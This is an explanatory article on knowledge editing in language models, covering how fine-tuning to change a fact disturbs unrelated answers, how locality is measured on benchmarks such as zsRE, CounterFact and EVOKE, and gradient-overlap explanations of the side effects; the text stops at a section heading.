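# Keeping Unedited Knowledge Unchanged When Fine-Tuning a Whole Language Model to Edit Facts

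## What a fact edit is and how its side effects are measured

Knowledge editing, often called model editing, means changing particular facts that a trained language model gives in its answers, without retraining it from scratch. Language models learn facts from their training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. A little extra training on a new fact usually changes the answer, but it also tends to change answers that were meant to stay the same, and much of the research is about preventing that. Mazzia, Pedrani and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Knowledge Editing of Neural Networks*, trace the first formal statements of the problem to 2020.

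### Parameters, loss and gradient steps

A language model is a long calculation whose result depends on a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters or weights. BERT-Base, which early editing experiments often used, has 110 million of them; the models in recent experiments mostly have seven or eight billion. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model returns a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence it takes a likely token, appends it to the text, and repeats. (BERT fills in a blank instead of continuing a text, but the arithmetic of training is the same.)

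Training needs a number for how wrong those probabilities are. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, summed or averaged over the tokens of the answer. A correct token with probability 0.01 costs 4.6, and one with probability 0.9 costs about 0.1. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly. A gradient step moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

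$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. Fine-tuning starts from a trained model and repeats this step on a small amount of new data. The formula contains only the loss on the new data, so it includes no term for how the step changes the model's other answers.

### An edit and the demands on it

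An edit is a request to change one fact that a model has memorised. *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* (Zhu, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that may have memorised Eliud Kipchoge as the marathon world record holder, although someone will eventually run faster. According to World Athletics' *Ratified* (2026), the record has since passed to Kelvin Kiptum, who ran 2:00:35 in Chicago in October 2023, and then to Sabastian Sawe, who ran 1:59:30 in London on 26 April 2026. A model whose training text stops in 2025 will most likely still answer Kiptum. The edit to update it consists of a prompt ("The men's marathon world record holder is") and an edit target, which is the new answer the model should produce ("Sabastian Sawe").

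Researchers ask three things of the edited model, and each has its own score:

- Reliability is the share of edits for which the edited model gives the edit target.
- Generalization is the share of rephrased edit prompts that also get the edit target. "Who has run the fastest official marathon?" should now bring up Sawe too.
- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the edited model still answers as the original model did. The women's record should stay where it was, and so should the capital of Kenya.

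Mazzia and colleagues point out that some papers use "efficacy" for reliability, "paraphrase" for generalization and "specificity" for locality. None of the three measures covers the consequences of an edit, such as the age of the current record holder. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, measure these separately as portability.

### The ideal problem, and why nobody solves it

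Zhu and colleagues wrote down what an editor would ideally do. Let $E$ be a set of $m$ example texts that state the edited facts, $U$ a set of $n$ texts that support all the unedited ones, and $\theta_0$ the original parameters. Then:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{x\in E} L(x;\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x'\in U}\big(L(x';\theta)-L(x';\theta_0)\big)\le\delta$$

The goal is to minimize the loss on the edited facts while letting the average loss on the unedited facts rise by at most a small amount $\delta$.

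Even this ideal is a bit lenient, because it constrains only an average. A large loss on one fact barely changes the average over a thousand facts that hardly moved, and an improvement on one fact can offset damage to another. Wang and colleagues state a stricter version, in which the edited model must give exactly the same output as the original on every input outside the scope of the edits.

Neither version is practical to optimise directly. Checking the average means computing the loss on every text in $U$ each time the weights change. One of the two benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues built has 1,282,567 training questions, which cover only 34,039 facts. That benchmark at least comes with a list, but nobody can write out everything a general-purpose model's parameters encode, and Wang and colleagues note that the space of unrelated inputs may be infinite.

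So every method replaces the constraint with one that can be checked. Zhu and colleagues limited how far the weights could move. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, required the outputs to stay close to the original ones on a finite sample of other inputs. Other methods mix unedited facts into the training data, or allow only weight changes that should have little effect on those facts. Because a model can fully satisfy the substitute and still violate the original constraint, it matters a great deal how the damage is measured after the edit.

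### Global and localized fine-tuning

Global fine-tuning can change any parameter of the model, while localized fine-tuning can change only chosen layers or matrices and freezes the rest.

Wang and colleagues sort editing methods along similar lines, using "global optimization" for methods that update all the parameters. (The category also includes some methods where a second network computes the update, and a few that train only small add-on matrices.) They conclude that global methods generalize well but preserve unedited knowledge poorly, because updating all the parameters changes related knowledge along with the edited fact and just as easily disturbs unrelated knowledge. They also count the resources needed to train every parameter as a drawback. Their conclusion summarises other people's experiments and needs some care, because "fine-tuning" in a results table often means the localized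 kind. The FT baseline in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) trains one matrix in one layer. LocFT-BF, a more recent method from *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), is also localized by design, so scores for either method are only indirect evidence about global fine-tuning.

### Two test sets: zsRE and CounterFact

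Most published scores come from two collections of edits. The older is zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), a question-answering dataset that researchers adapted for editing. In one record, the question is "What year was Panzer 58 commissioned?" and the edit target is 1958. A rephrased version of the question tests generalization, and an unrelated question about when the Wave Hill walk-off ended tests locality. The edit targets in this widely used version are true. Zhu and colleagues built a different version with false targets. For example, one edit changes the location of the Della Pia Glacier from Antarctica to Asia.

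Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to insert into a model. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. It includes two rephrased prompts and ten "neighborhood" prompts about other organisations that really are in Ankara, such as the broadcaster TRT Haber and the Turkish Red Crescent. A clumsy edit would probably change the model's answers about these organisations too.

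Measured locality depends heavily on whether the test is zsRE or CounterFact. When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned one layer of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on zsRE's unrelated questions fell from 24.2% to 23.2%, which looks harmless. On CounterFact, the same kind of training cut the neighborhood score from 78.1% to 40.4%. They attribute the difference to zsRE drawing its unrelated questions at random from a huge range of facts, while side effects mostly fall on neighboring facts. The CounterFact edits also did well on rephrased prompts (87.9%), so the trade-off that Wang and colleagues describe for global methods also appears when only one layer is trained.

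But CounterFact's scoring can also miss side effects. A model passes a neighborhood prompt if it gives "Ankara" a higher probability than "Glasgow", so it can pass even if it now puts TRT Haber in Istanbul.

### Four measures of damage

Papers report at least four different quantities as evidence that an edit left the rest of the model alone.

Accuracy on unedited facts is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers correctly, according to the dataset's answer key. Some papers instead report the relative drop in accuracy, called drawdown. Agreement with the original model is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model answers the same way as the original, whether the answer is right or wrong. This is locality in the strict sense, and De Cao and colleagues call it retain accuracy.

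The third measure looks behind the answer at the probabilities. If $p(c)$ is the original model's probability for an output $c$, and $q(c)$ is the edited model's, then the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p(c)\log\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows when the edited model gives a low probability to something the original model gave a high probability.

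Capability is the average score on general benchmarks, such as mathematics and reading tests. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) used two such benchmarks as controls. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage, and in HellaSwag, it must pick the sensible continuation of a scene.

An invented case shows how far these can come apart. Suppose someone edits the marathon record and then asks four unrelated questions.

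| Question | Correct | Original model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia? | Canberra | Canberra | Sydney |
| Author of *Middlemarch*? | George Eliot | Charlotte Brontë | George Eliot |
| Highest mountain in Africa? | Kilimanjaro | Mount Kenya | Mount Meru |
| Year of Bell's telephone patent? | 1876 | 1876 | 1876 |

Accuracy is two out of four both before and after the edit, so drawdown is zero. Agreement is one out of four. The model's probabilities may have changed even on the patent question, where its answer stayed the same. Suppose the original model gave 1876 a probability of 0.90 and two other years 0.05 each, while the edited model gives 1876 a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. The top answer is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.55, and sampled answers will now be wrong six times in ten instead of one in ten. Meanwhile, the score on a mathematics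 benchmark could stay exactly the same, since it tests none of these facts. An edit can also leave short factual answers unchanged but make the model worse at multi-step problems.

De Cao and colleagues argue that an unrequested change from a wrong answer to a right one still counts as damage. People who run a model in production may have analysed and tested its predictions at length, and they may rely on its probabilities too, so any unrequested change undoes some of that work. This argument is less compelling for someone who only wants correct answers, but an accidental correction is still a sign that the edit affected more than it was meant to.

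In real models, accuracy on unrelated questions can suggest that editing improved the model even when it changed most of the model's predictions on those questions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, made 2,000 zsRE edits at once to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used MEMIT, an editor that calculates a weight change for a few middle layers directly instead of training them, and varied how strongly it protected other knowledge. From the strongest protection to the weakest, the share of unrelated questions on which the model's top next token matched the original's fell from 82.6% to 29.4%. Exact-match accuracy on unrelated questions rose from 0.6% to 4.8% over the same range, compared with 0.2% for the unedited model.

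Part of the problem is the dataset's reference answers. Liu and colleagues found that Llama-3's own answers were consistent with them on only about 33% of zsRE's locality questions, and that even among those the wording matched exactly just 0.5% of the time. Accuracy plausibly rose, then, because 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer in the dataset's clipped style. The agreement figure also has a weakness, because it is based only on the first token after the question. A model that used to begin "The walk-off ended" and now begins "16 August" counts as changed. The 29.4% therefore probably overstates how much knowledge was lost, but it is still much better evidence of a change than the accuracy score, which protection hardly affected.

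### Teacher forcing and free generation

The tester must also choose between teacher forcing and free generation, which affects measurements of reliability and generalization as much as those of locality. In teacher forcing, the tester gives the model the correct preceding words of the answer at every position and checks whether it predicts the next one. In free generation, also called autoregressive decoding, the model continues from its own words.

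Suppose the edit target is "Sabastian Sawe" and each name counts as one token. A model that would have started with "Kelvin" gets the first token wrong. Under teacher forcing, the tester then supplies "Sabastian", the model predicts "Sawe", and it scores one half for an answer it would never have written. Liu and colleagues measured this partial credit on the zsRE questions where the unedited Llama-3 disagreed with the answer key, and found that it still got 37.6% of the answer tokens right under teacher forcing.

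Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, scored the same single edits under the customary test and a realistic one. Average reliability on zsRE was 95.6% under the customary test and 43.8% under the realistic one. Teacher forcing does not account for the whole difference. The realistic test also put instructions before the question, had another language model judge the result, and let the edited model write until it stopped by itself, whereas the customary test cuts the output off at the length of the edit target. Their fine-tuning baseline scored 100% on Llama-3-8B under teacher forcing, so every token of the target was already the model's top choice, and a model that always writes its top choice would reproduce the target from the same prompt. Yet the baseline scored 70.6% in the realistic test. The missing 29 points must come from the added instructions, the judge's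 standards, or whatever the model went on to write after the correct answer.

Evaluation practice has begun to change. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core metric and reports general capability separately. Many older scores still in use rely on teacher forcing, so they can't safely be compared with the newer ones.

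## How a gradient step for one fact changes unrelated answers

A gradient step for an edit changes weights that the model also uses for other answers. For a single small step, how far an unrelated answer shifts depends on how much its gradient overlaps with the edit's gradient.

### The first-order effect

Call the edit $x$ and any other prompt $x'$. Let $f(x')$ be one number that the model computes for $x'$, such as the logit of "Canberra" after a question about Australia's capital. (A logit is a token's raw score, before the model converts all the scores into probabilities.) The step moves each parameter $\theta_j$ by $-\eta$ times the slope of the edit loss in that parameter, and $f(x')$ responds according to its own slope there. Adding up the responses gives

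$$\Delta f(x')\approx-\eta\sum_j\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial\theta_j}\,\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\theta_j}$$

The sum is the inner product, or overlap, of two gradients. It runs over every trainable parameter, so in global fine-tuning of a current model it has billions of terms, and a parameter contributes only if both of its slopes are non-zero. Replacing $f(x')$ with the loss on $x'$ gives the change in that loss. The loss falls if the overlap is positive and rises if it is negative. The result is first-order because it treats the model as linear in its weights near their current values.

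Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect on the model's log-probabilities into three factors:

$$\Delta\log\pi(x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x)$$

$G$ is the model's predicted probabilities for the edit minus the desired ones, so it shrinks as the model learns the edit target. $K$ holds the gradient overlaps between the logits for $x'$ and those for $x$, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. In an introductory example with a small network that reads handwritten digits, a step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for images of a 9, which the network processes similarly, and barely affects images it processes differently.

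$K$ would be zero if the two inputs' gradients did not overlap in any weight matrix. For one matrix, the gradient from a single token is $\delta a^\top$, where $a$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. The overlap between two such gradients is $(\delta\cdot\delta')(a\cdot a')$, which is zero only when the activations or the error signals are perpendicular. Two English questions that both ask for a short factual answer will rarely meet that condition in every layer. Contributions from different layers may have opposite signs and partly cancel, but there is no reason for them to cancel exactly. Zhu and colleagues similarly describe each fact as stored across many weights, each of which can affect many facts.

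The edit loss has no term for other answers, so training doesn't correct changes to them. Two weight changes that produce the edit target equally well have the same loss, even if one also changes the model's answer when asked for the capital of Australia.

A small shift in logits can change an answer. In *What Will My Model Forget?*, Jin and Ren (2024) corrected FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model from Google, on a multiple-choice question about evaluation research. The model then got a seemingly unrelated question wrong, which asked whether two sentences about losing weight quickly were duplicates. On the corrected question, the logits of "not" and "duplicates" had dropped by 3.38 and 3.78, which made no difference because both words already had almost no probability there. About a tenth of the drop carried over to the weight-loss question, 0.26 for "not" and 0.40 for "duplicates". "Duplicates"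 had been ahead by only 0.07, so the answer became "not duplicates".

### A memory with two keys

The smallest model that shows the effect is a linear memory, a matrix $W$ that returns a value when multiplied by a key. Suppose it stores values under two keys of length one, $k_1=(1,0)$ and $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$, and an edit has to change the value at $k_1$ by $d$. The smallest weight change that does so, measured by the sum of squares, is $\Delta W=d\,k_1^\top$. At the other key it produces

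$$\Delta W\,k_2=d\,(k_1\cdot k_2)=0.6\,d$$

If each value is a single number and $W=(5,10)$, the memory returns 5 at $k_1=(1,0)$ and $0.6\cdot 5+0.8\cdot 10=11$ at $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$. Changing $W$ to $(15,10)$ raises the first value to 15, but it also raises the second from 11 to 17, although the edit was meant to change only the first.

Gradient descent on the squared error at $k_1$ reaches exactly this solution. Each step is a multiple of $k_1^\top$, so the second weight never changes. Lowering the second weight at the same time would have preserved the value at $k_2$, but that would not reduce the edit loss. The value at a key perpendicular to $k_1$ would not have changed. However, a space of $n$ dimensions can contain at most $n$ mutually perpendicular keys, and a language model stores far more facts than its layers have dimensions.

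Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, apply the same picture to language models. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as Milan, and each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. A gradient step on a new fact with key $k_j$ and answer $a$ changes the score of answer $y$ for another subject, with key $k_h$, by

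$$\eta\;\big(u_y\cdot(u_a-\bar u)\big)\,\big(k_j\cdot k_h\big)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The first bracket determines which answers gain or lose, and the second determines how strongly the change reaches a given subject. Teaching the model that the invented city of Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes Milan toward Greece too. Milan's answer flips only if the push exceeds the lead that Italy had over Greece.

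One experiment tested this by teaching the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 the countries of 10,000 made-up places. Some names recombined pieces of real ones (Bergamo and Pasadena give Bergadena), some were random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", and two other groups had names between these two types. Before training, the researchers measured how similar the model's representations of the made-up places were to those of real cities. After training, they measured how far accuracy on real facts outside the training data had dropped from its peak.

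| Made-up names | Similarity to real cities | Drop in accuracy on real facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The formula predicts the order correctly but not the proportions, since similarity rises by a factor of 1.6 from top to bottom while the damage rises by a factor of five. Kaplan and colleagues say that their account predicts only the order. The contrast was starker with a million made-up places, where the damage was 39 points for name-like places and between 0 and 4 points for random identifiers. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that new facts simply use up the model's storage space, since both groups contained the same number of facts and the model learned all of them.

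### What the optimiser adds

The derivation so far assumes plain gradient descent, where a weight with a small slope moves a small distance. Most fine-tuning uses an adaptive optimiser such as RMSProp, Adam or AdamW, which gives each weight its own step size. RMSProp divides the slope $g_j$ by the square root of $v_j$, a running average of that weight's squared slopes:

$$\Delta\theta_j=-\eta\,\frac{g_j}{\sqrt{v_j}+\epsilon}$$

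The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny and only prevents division by zero. If the running average starts at zero, after the first step it is a fixed fraction of $g_j^2$. Dividing by its square root cancels the size of the slope and leaves only its sign, so nearly every weight moves the same distance.

De Cao and colleagues used RMSProp to edit BART, a model they had trained to answer questions. The largest gradients were in the first layer of the encoder, which reads the question, and the last layer of the decoder, which writes the answer, but the weights changed almost uniformly across all the layers. With RMSProp, relative gradient sizes begin to affect the weight changes only after a couple of steps, and most of their edits needed just one.

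A made-up example with two weights shows why this could matter for locality. Suppose the edit loss has slopes of 1 and 0.01 with respect to the two weights, and an unrelated output has slopes of 0.1 and 1.

| | Reduction in edit loss | Shift in unrelated output |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient step | 1.0001 η | 0.11 η |
| Equal-distance step | 1.01 η | 1.1 η |

The second weight hardly helps the edit, but moving it as far as the first makes the side effect ten times larger. In a real network, many of these extra contributions would have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the increase may be much smaller. De Cao and colleagues did not rerun their edits with plain gradient descent, but a later experiment made that comparison for a longer run of facts. Its results, described below, suggest that the optimiser isn't the main cause.

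### The first benchmark: 32 facts in BERT

In 2020, Zhu and colleagues measured the effects of fine-tuning without any constraint on the weights. They took 32 facts from T-REx, a collection of facts paired with supporting sentences, and replaced each correct answer with another that fits the same relation. They updated all the supporting sentences to match and trained BERT-Base on those sentences alone. The test questions were worded differently from the training sentences, so a model could not pass by repeating a memorised string.

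Before the edits, the pretrained model predicted 28.85% of the benchmark's facts correctly. A second version, first fine-tuned on the original facts, predicted 50.50% correctly, and a model with random weights predicted none. Each run trained only one of BERT's twelve blocks (its layers, numbered from 0) and froze the others. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Starting model | Block trained | Accuracy on changed facts | Accuracy on other facts |
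|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0 | 19.38% | 0.63% |
| | 5 | 21.25% | 0.33% |
| | 11 | 20.00% | 0.53% |
| Pretrained | 0 | 75.00% | 0.30% |
| | 5 | 66.25% | 0.83% |
| | 11 | 67.50% | 0.49% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on the original facts | 0 | 77.50% | 0.37% |
| | 5 | 77.50% | 15.09% |
| | 11 | 82.50% | 1.12% |

The pretrained model learned most of the changes but lost most of the other facts. With block 0 trained, it scored 0.30% on those other facts, no better than the models that had started from random weights. Even with the best result in the last column, 15.09%, the model lost about 70% of what it had known.

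Freezing eleven of twelve blocks was therefore not enough. Freezing a block removes its terms from the sum in the overlap formula but does not limit the remaining terms, and one block of BERT-Base still has about seven million weights. Zhu and colleagues set no limit on how far training on the new facts could move those weights.

### Measurements on current models

Current models are much larger and better trained, and they don't usually collapse like this, but the side effects are still large. Kaplan and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 16,000 questions. Before training, the model reliably answered half of them correctly and never got the other half right, so the second half resembles a set of edits. They then tested it on other questions that it had reliably answered before. Accuracy on these peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question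 format, then fell to 78% as it learned the new facts. When they trained only on questions the model could already answer, accuracy finished at about 96%, so the drop came from the new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed the same pattern.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) test the overlap formula most directly in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*. They split the questions in four multiple-choice benchmarks into those a model got wrong, which became its training data, and those it got right. They then computed the gradient overlap between the training data and the questions the model got right. Among questions with negative overlap, forgetting was concentrated where the overlap was most negative. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 forgot 36.0% of the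 third of those questions with the most negative overlap and 0.9% of the third with the least negative. The contrast was similar in most of the twenty combinations of model and benchmark, but the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 had nearly equal rates on medical questions (12.6% and 11.1%).

They also looked at the terms of the sum one parameter at a time. Roughly half to three quarters of the parameters had negative terms, meaning that their movement raised the loss on known questions. The rest had positive terms, so their movement lowered that loss. For Qwen on MMLU, the positive terms added up to 710 and the negative ones to −1,242, so the forgetting, a total of −532, was the net result of two larger effects. All the questions were multiple-choice, so some of the conflict may concern the choice of answer letter rather than the facts themselves.

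Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, asked whether less sharing of weights means less damage. They taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 facts from the quiz dataset TriviaQA in sequence, using a batch of 64 paraphrases for each fact. They then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Full fine-tuning cut F1 by 89%, while LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small add-on matrices, cut it by 71%.

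The third method needed a modified model, in which a table of a million memory slots replaced the usual network in one layer. Each token reads only a few of these slots. For each batch, the method trained only the 500 slots that the batch used heavily and ordinary text used rarely. The NaturalQuestions score fell by only 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well as with the other methods. This comparison changes both the architecture and the number of trained weights, so it doesn't isolate the effect of sharing weights. Comparing variants within the modified model is a better test. The model learned about as much but forgot more when training updated every slot the batch used. The same happened when slots were chosen by how often the batch used them, regardless of whether other text used them too. Both results fit the explanation that damage comes through shared weights.

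The 89% figure is for AdamW. Lin and colleagues repeated full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent and concluded that it forgets less but also learns less. At the learning rate where the model learned the most, however, its TriviaQA score reached 0.65, compared with over 0.7 for AdamW, and its NaturalQuestions score was 0.01. The NaturalQuestions score was 0.14 at the smallest learning rates, where the model learned nothing, so the loss was roughly nine tenths, about the same as with AdamW. Adaptive step sizes may make a single early step less selective, but over 1,000 facts plain gradient descent caused about as much forgetting once the model had learned a comparable amount.

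As well as losing correct answers, a model can start using newly learned words in unrelated ones. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model, to generate 1,320 short texts, each built around one of twelve keywords, and trained another model on one text per run. In each run, the text filled one of the eight places in every training batch, for 20 to 40 batches. After learning a text that associates joy with the colour vermilion, the model also gave vermilion as the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin. The researchers call this priming, and measure it by how many times more probable the keyword becomes after prompts on the same theme. The effect was much weaker for prompts on other themes, such as jobs or countries.

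The best predictor of priming was the probability that the model assigned to the keyword in its text before training. Priming was common when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was little above that. This held for PaLM-2, Gemma and Llama models. Three presentations of a text, spaced twenty batches apart, were enough for the relationship to appear. The relationship also seems to be causal. When Sun and colleagues reworded the texts that primed most to make the keyword more probable, priming fell by a median of 75% in PaLM-2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. This is a problem for editing because the model usually assigns a low probability to the edit target.

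It is still unclear why surprise matters so much. The factor $G$ does not explain it on its own, since tokens with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 are both almost the full distance from the target, so their first steps are about equally strong. An improbable word does need a larger total change before the model learns it, but if that were the reason, priming should grow in step with memorisation. It did over the first five steps in PaLM-2, but not in Gemma or Llama. Oddly, discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes in PaLM-2 removed a median of 96% of the priming and left memorisation of the text largely intact. Most of the priming therefore came from the weights that moved furthest.

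### Where the first-order account stops holding

The formula is exact only for a vanishingly small step. For a real step, Ren and Sutherland's error term grows with the square of the step size and with the size of the gradients, so a step small enough for the formula to be accurate on one input can be too large on another. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* points out that earlier studies had assumed, without measuring, that fine-tuning stays close to the straight-line approximation.

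When an edit takes many steps, both gradients change as the weights move. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable, and their checks on the digit network and on language models support this. Even so, effects can reverse during training. They fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models on 5,000 prompts with preferred responses and tracked the probability of responses that were not in the training data. Rephrased versions of a trained response first became more likely, as a positive overlap would suggest, and later less likely. They attribute the reversal to the upward effect of similar text weakening as $G$ shrinks, while training keeps shifting probability from all the alternatives to the trained response. A calculation made at the first step would have predicted the wrong direction for the end of training.

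The linear memory has a similar weakness, since it assumes that the keys remain fixed. In the experiment with made-up places, Kaplan and colleagues tracked the internal representations of real entities that were not in the training data. These drifted by about 5% while the model learned the question format. Training on places with random identifiers caused no further drift, but training on places with name-like labels increased the drift to about 11%. Learning the new facts had therefore changed the keys of the old ones as well as the values stored under them.

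Simple measures of similarity also fail on some models. Computing gradient overlaps for every pair of prompts takes far too much compute, so Jin and Ren trained a small model to estimate how much of one example's logit change would carry over to another. It predicted which answers would flip reasonably well for BART0, an instruction-tuned version of BART, but failed for FLAN-T5. A less interpretable classifier, which compared learned representations of the two examples and predicted forgetting directly, did better on both.

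Finally, the formula describes logits, but the answer depends on which logit is highest. The same shift of 0.3 leaves a confident answer unchanged and flips a close one. In longer answers, one flipped word changes the context for every word after it. De Cao and colleagues give a related explanation for why their question-answering model, which writes out its answers, was more sensitive to small weight changes than their fact-checking model, which only chooses between true and false.

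## Overfitting to the new answer

Side effects also depend on how long training lasts. An edit usually supplies one prompt and one answer, and fine-tuning repeats the gradient step on that pair, often dozens of times. Many of those steps come after the model already gives the new answer.

### Why training continues past success

For a single answer token $a$, the cross-entropy loss written in terms of the logits $z_v$ is

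$$\ell=-\log p_a=-z_a+\log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The slope of the second term in $z_v$ is $e^{z_v}$ divided by the whole sum, which is the model's probability $p_v$. The first term adds −1 for the edit target and nothing for the other tokens, so

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial z_v}=p_v-\mathbf{1}[v=a]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=a]$ is 1 for the target and 0 otherwise. A gradient step on the logits raises the target in proportion to $1-p_a$ and lowers every other token in proportion to its own probability. Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026), in *KLOD*, point out two problems with this for editing.

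The first is that the loss keeps falling as $p_a$ approaches 1. If a model always writes its most probable token, a one-token edit has succeeded by the time the target's probability passes 0.5, but the loss there is still 0.69. It falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and 0.01 at 0.99. Going from 0.5 to 0.99 means raising the target's logit by 4.6 relative to all the other tokens combined, and reaching 0.999 takes another 2.3, though the answer stays the same throughout. The gradient shrinks as the probability rises, which slows plain gradient descent, but an adaptive optimiser partly cancels the slowdown.

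The second problem is that the loss has no term for the balance among the other tokens. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and one step of size 1, applied directly to the logits:

| Token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit target | 0.05 | +0.95 | 0.18 |
| Second token | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.47 |
| Third token | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.35 |

The second token was 1.71 times as probable as the third and is now about 1.34 times as probable, a change the edit didn't require. This hardly matters on the edit prompt itself, because neither token is the wanted answer. But part of the change carries over to related prompts, where one of them may be correct. If half carries over, the second token's logit falls by 0.125 relative to the third's, and the two tokens swap ranks on any prompt where the second led by less than that.

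Thousands of edits may leave little of the original balance among the probabilities of non-target tokens. Jeong and colleagues made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct by training one matrix in one layer with ordinary cross-entropy. On the edit prompts, the KL divergence between the non-target token probabilities before and after editing was 9.0, compared with 0.55 in the earlier example about Bell's patent.

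### New answers in the wrong places

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, studied how rewarding a new answer too strongly affects a model's answers to other questions. After an edit that makes Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft, a model may also answer "Steve Jobs" when asked which college the founder of Microsoft attended. They call this Editing Overfit. The new answer becomes unusually probable after any prompt that involves the edited subject or relation, even where it makes no sense.

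Their benchmark, EVOKE, contains 1,489 false edits from CounterFact and another editing dataset, RippleEdits. As well as the edit prompt and its paraphrases, it has four kinds of question that call for a different answer. One edit moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia:

| Task | Example prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | Which food is Spike Hughes's home city known for? | Cheesesteaks |
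| Subject specificity | The profession of Spike Hughes is | musician |
| Relation specificity | Max Mosley originates from | London |
| Prefix distraction | Spike Hughes originates from Philadelphia. Max Mosley originates from | London |

The tasks use 10,310 relation prompts, 822 multi-hop prompts and 458 subject prompts. Zhang and colleagues reused the relation prompts for prefix distraction by putting the edited fact in front of each one. They also had GPT-4o reword multi-hop prompts that gave away the type of answer, since even an unedited model might guess the answers.

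They tested five editors. Two were plain fine-tuning and FT-L, a version that limits how far each weight may move. MEND uses a second network to convert the gradient into a weight update. ROME calculates a change to one matrix directly, using the model's representation of the subject, and MEMIT extends this to several layers. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B, which do not include MEND. The first four rows give the average probability of the edit target where it is the wrong answer. The last row gives the share of paraphrases on which the edit target was more probable than the old answer.

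| | Unedited | Fine-tuning | FT-L | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop reasoning | 1.8% | 27.7% | 2.6% | 21.7% | 30.5% |
| Subject specificity | 0.7% | 9.7% | 1.1% | 21.8% | 39.1% |
| Relation specificity | 1.2% | 23.1% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| Prefix distraction | 16.4% | 51.5% | 16.9% | 22.8% | 40.8% |
| Paraphrases | 15.1% | 92.5% | 21.5% | 93.6% | 96.8% |

Plain fine-tuning spread the new answer to other questions about the same subject and to other subjects. The correct answer was more probable than the new answer on 83% of relation prompts before editing and 19% afterwards. ROME and MEMIT mostly confined the damage to the edited subject. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to ROME and MEMIT tying the new answer to the subject's representation, while fine-tuning ties it to the whole prompt.

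The size of the effect varies between models. With plain fine-tuning, the edit target's average probability on multi-hop questions rose from 0.3% to 42.5% in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, but only to 4.6% in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and colleagues don't specify which layers they trained. They took most of their settings from Meng and colleagues, whose baseline trains a single layer, so these figures probably come from localized fine-tuning.

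Edited models pick up some consequences of the new fact. On Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the correct multi-hop answer rose from 9.3% to 12.2% with fine-tuning and to 25.0% with ROME. In many cases, though, the probability of the edit target rose even more.

### Two separate failures

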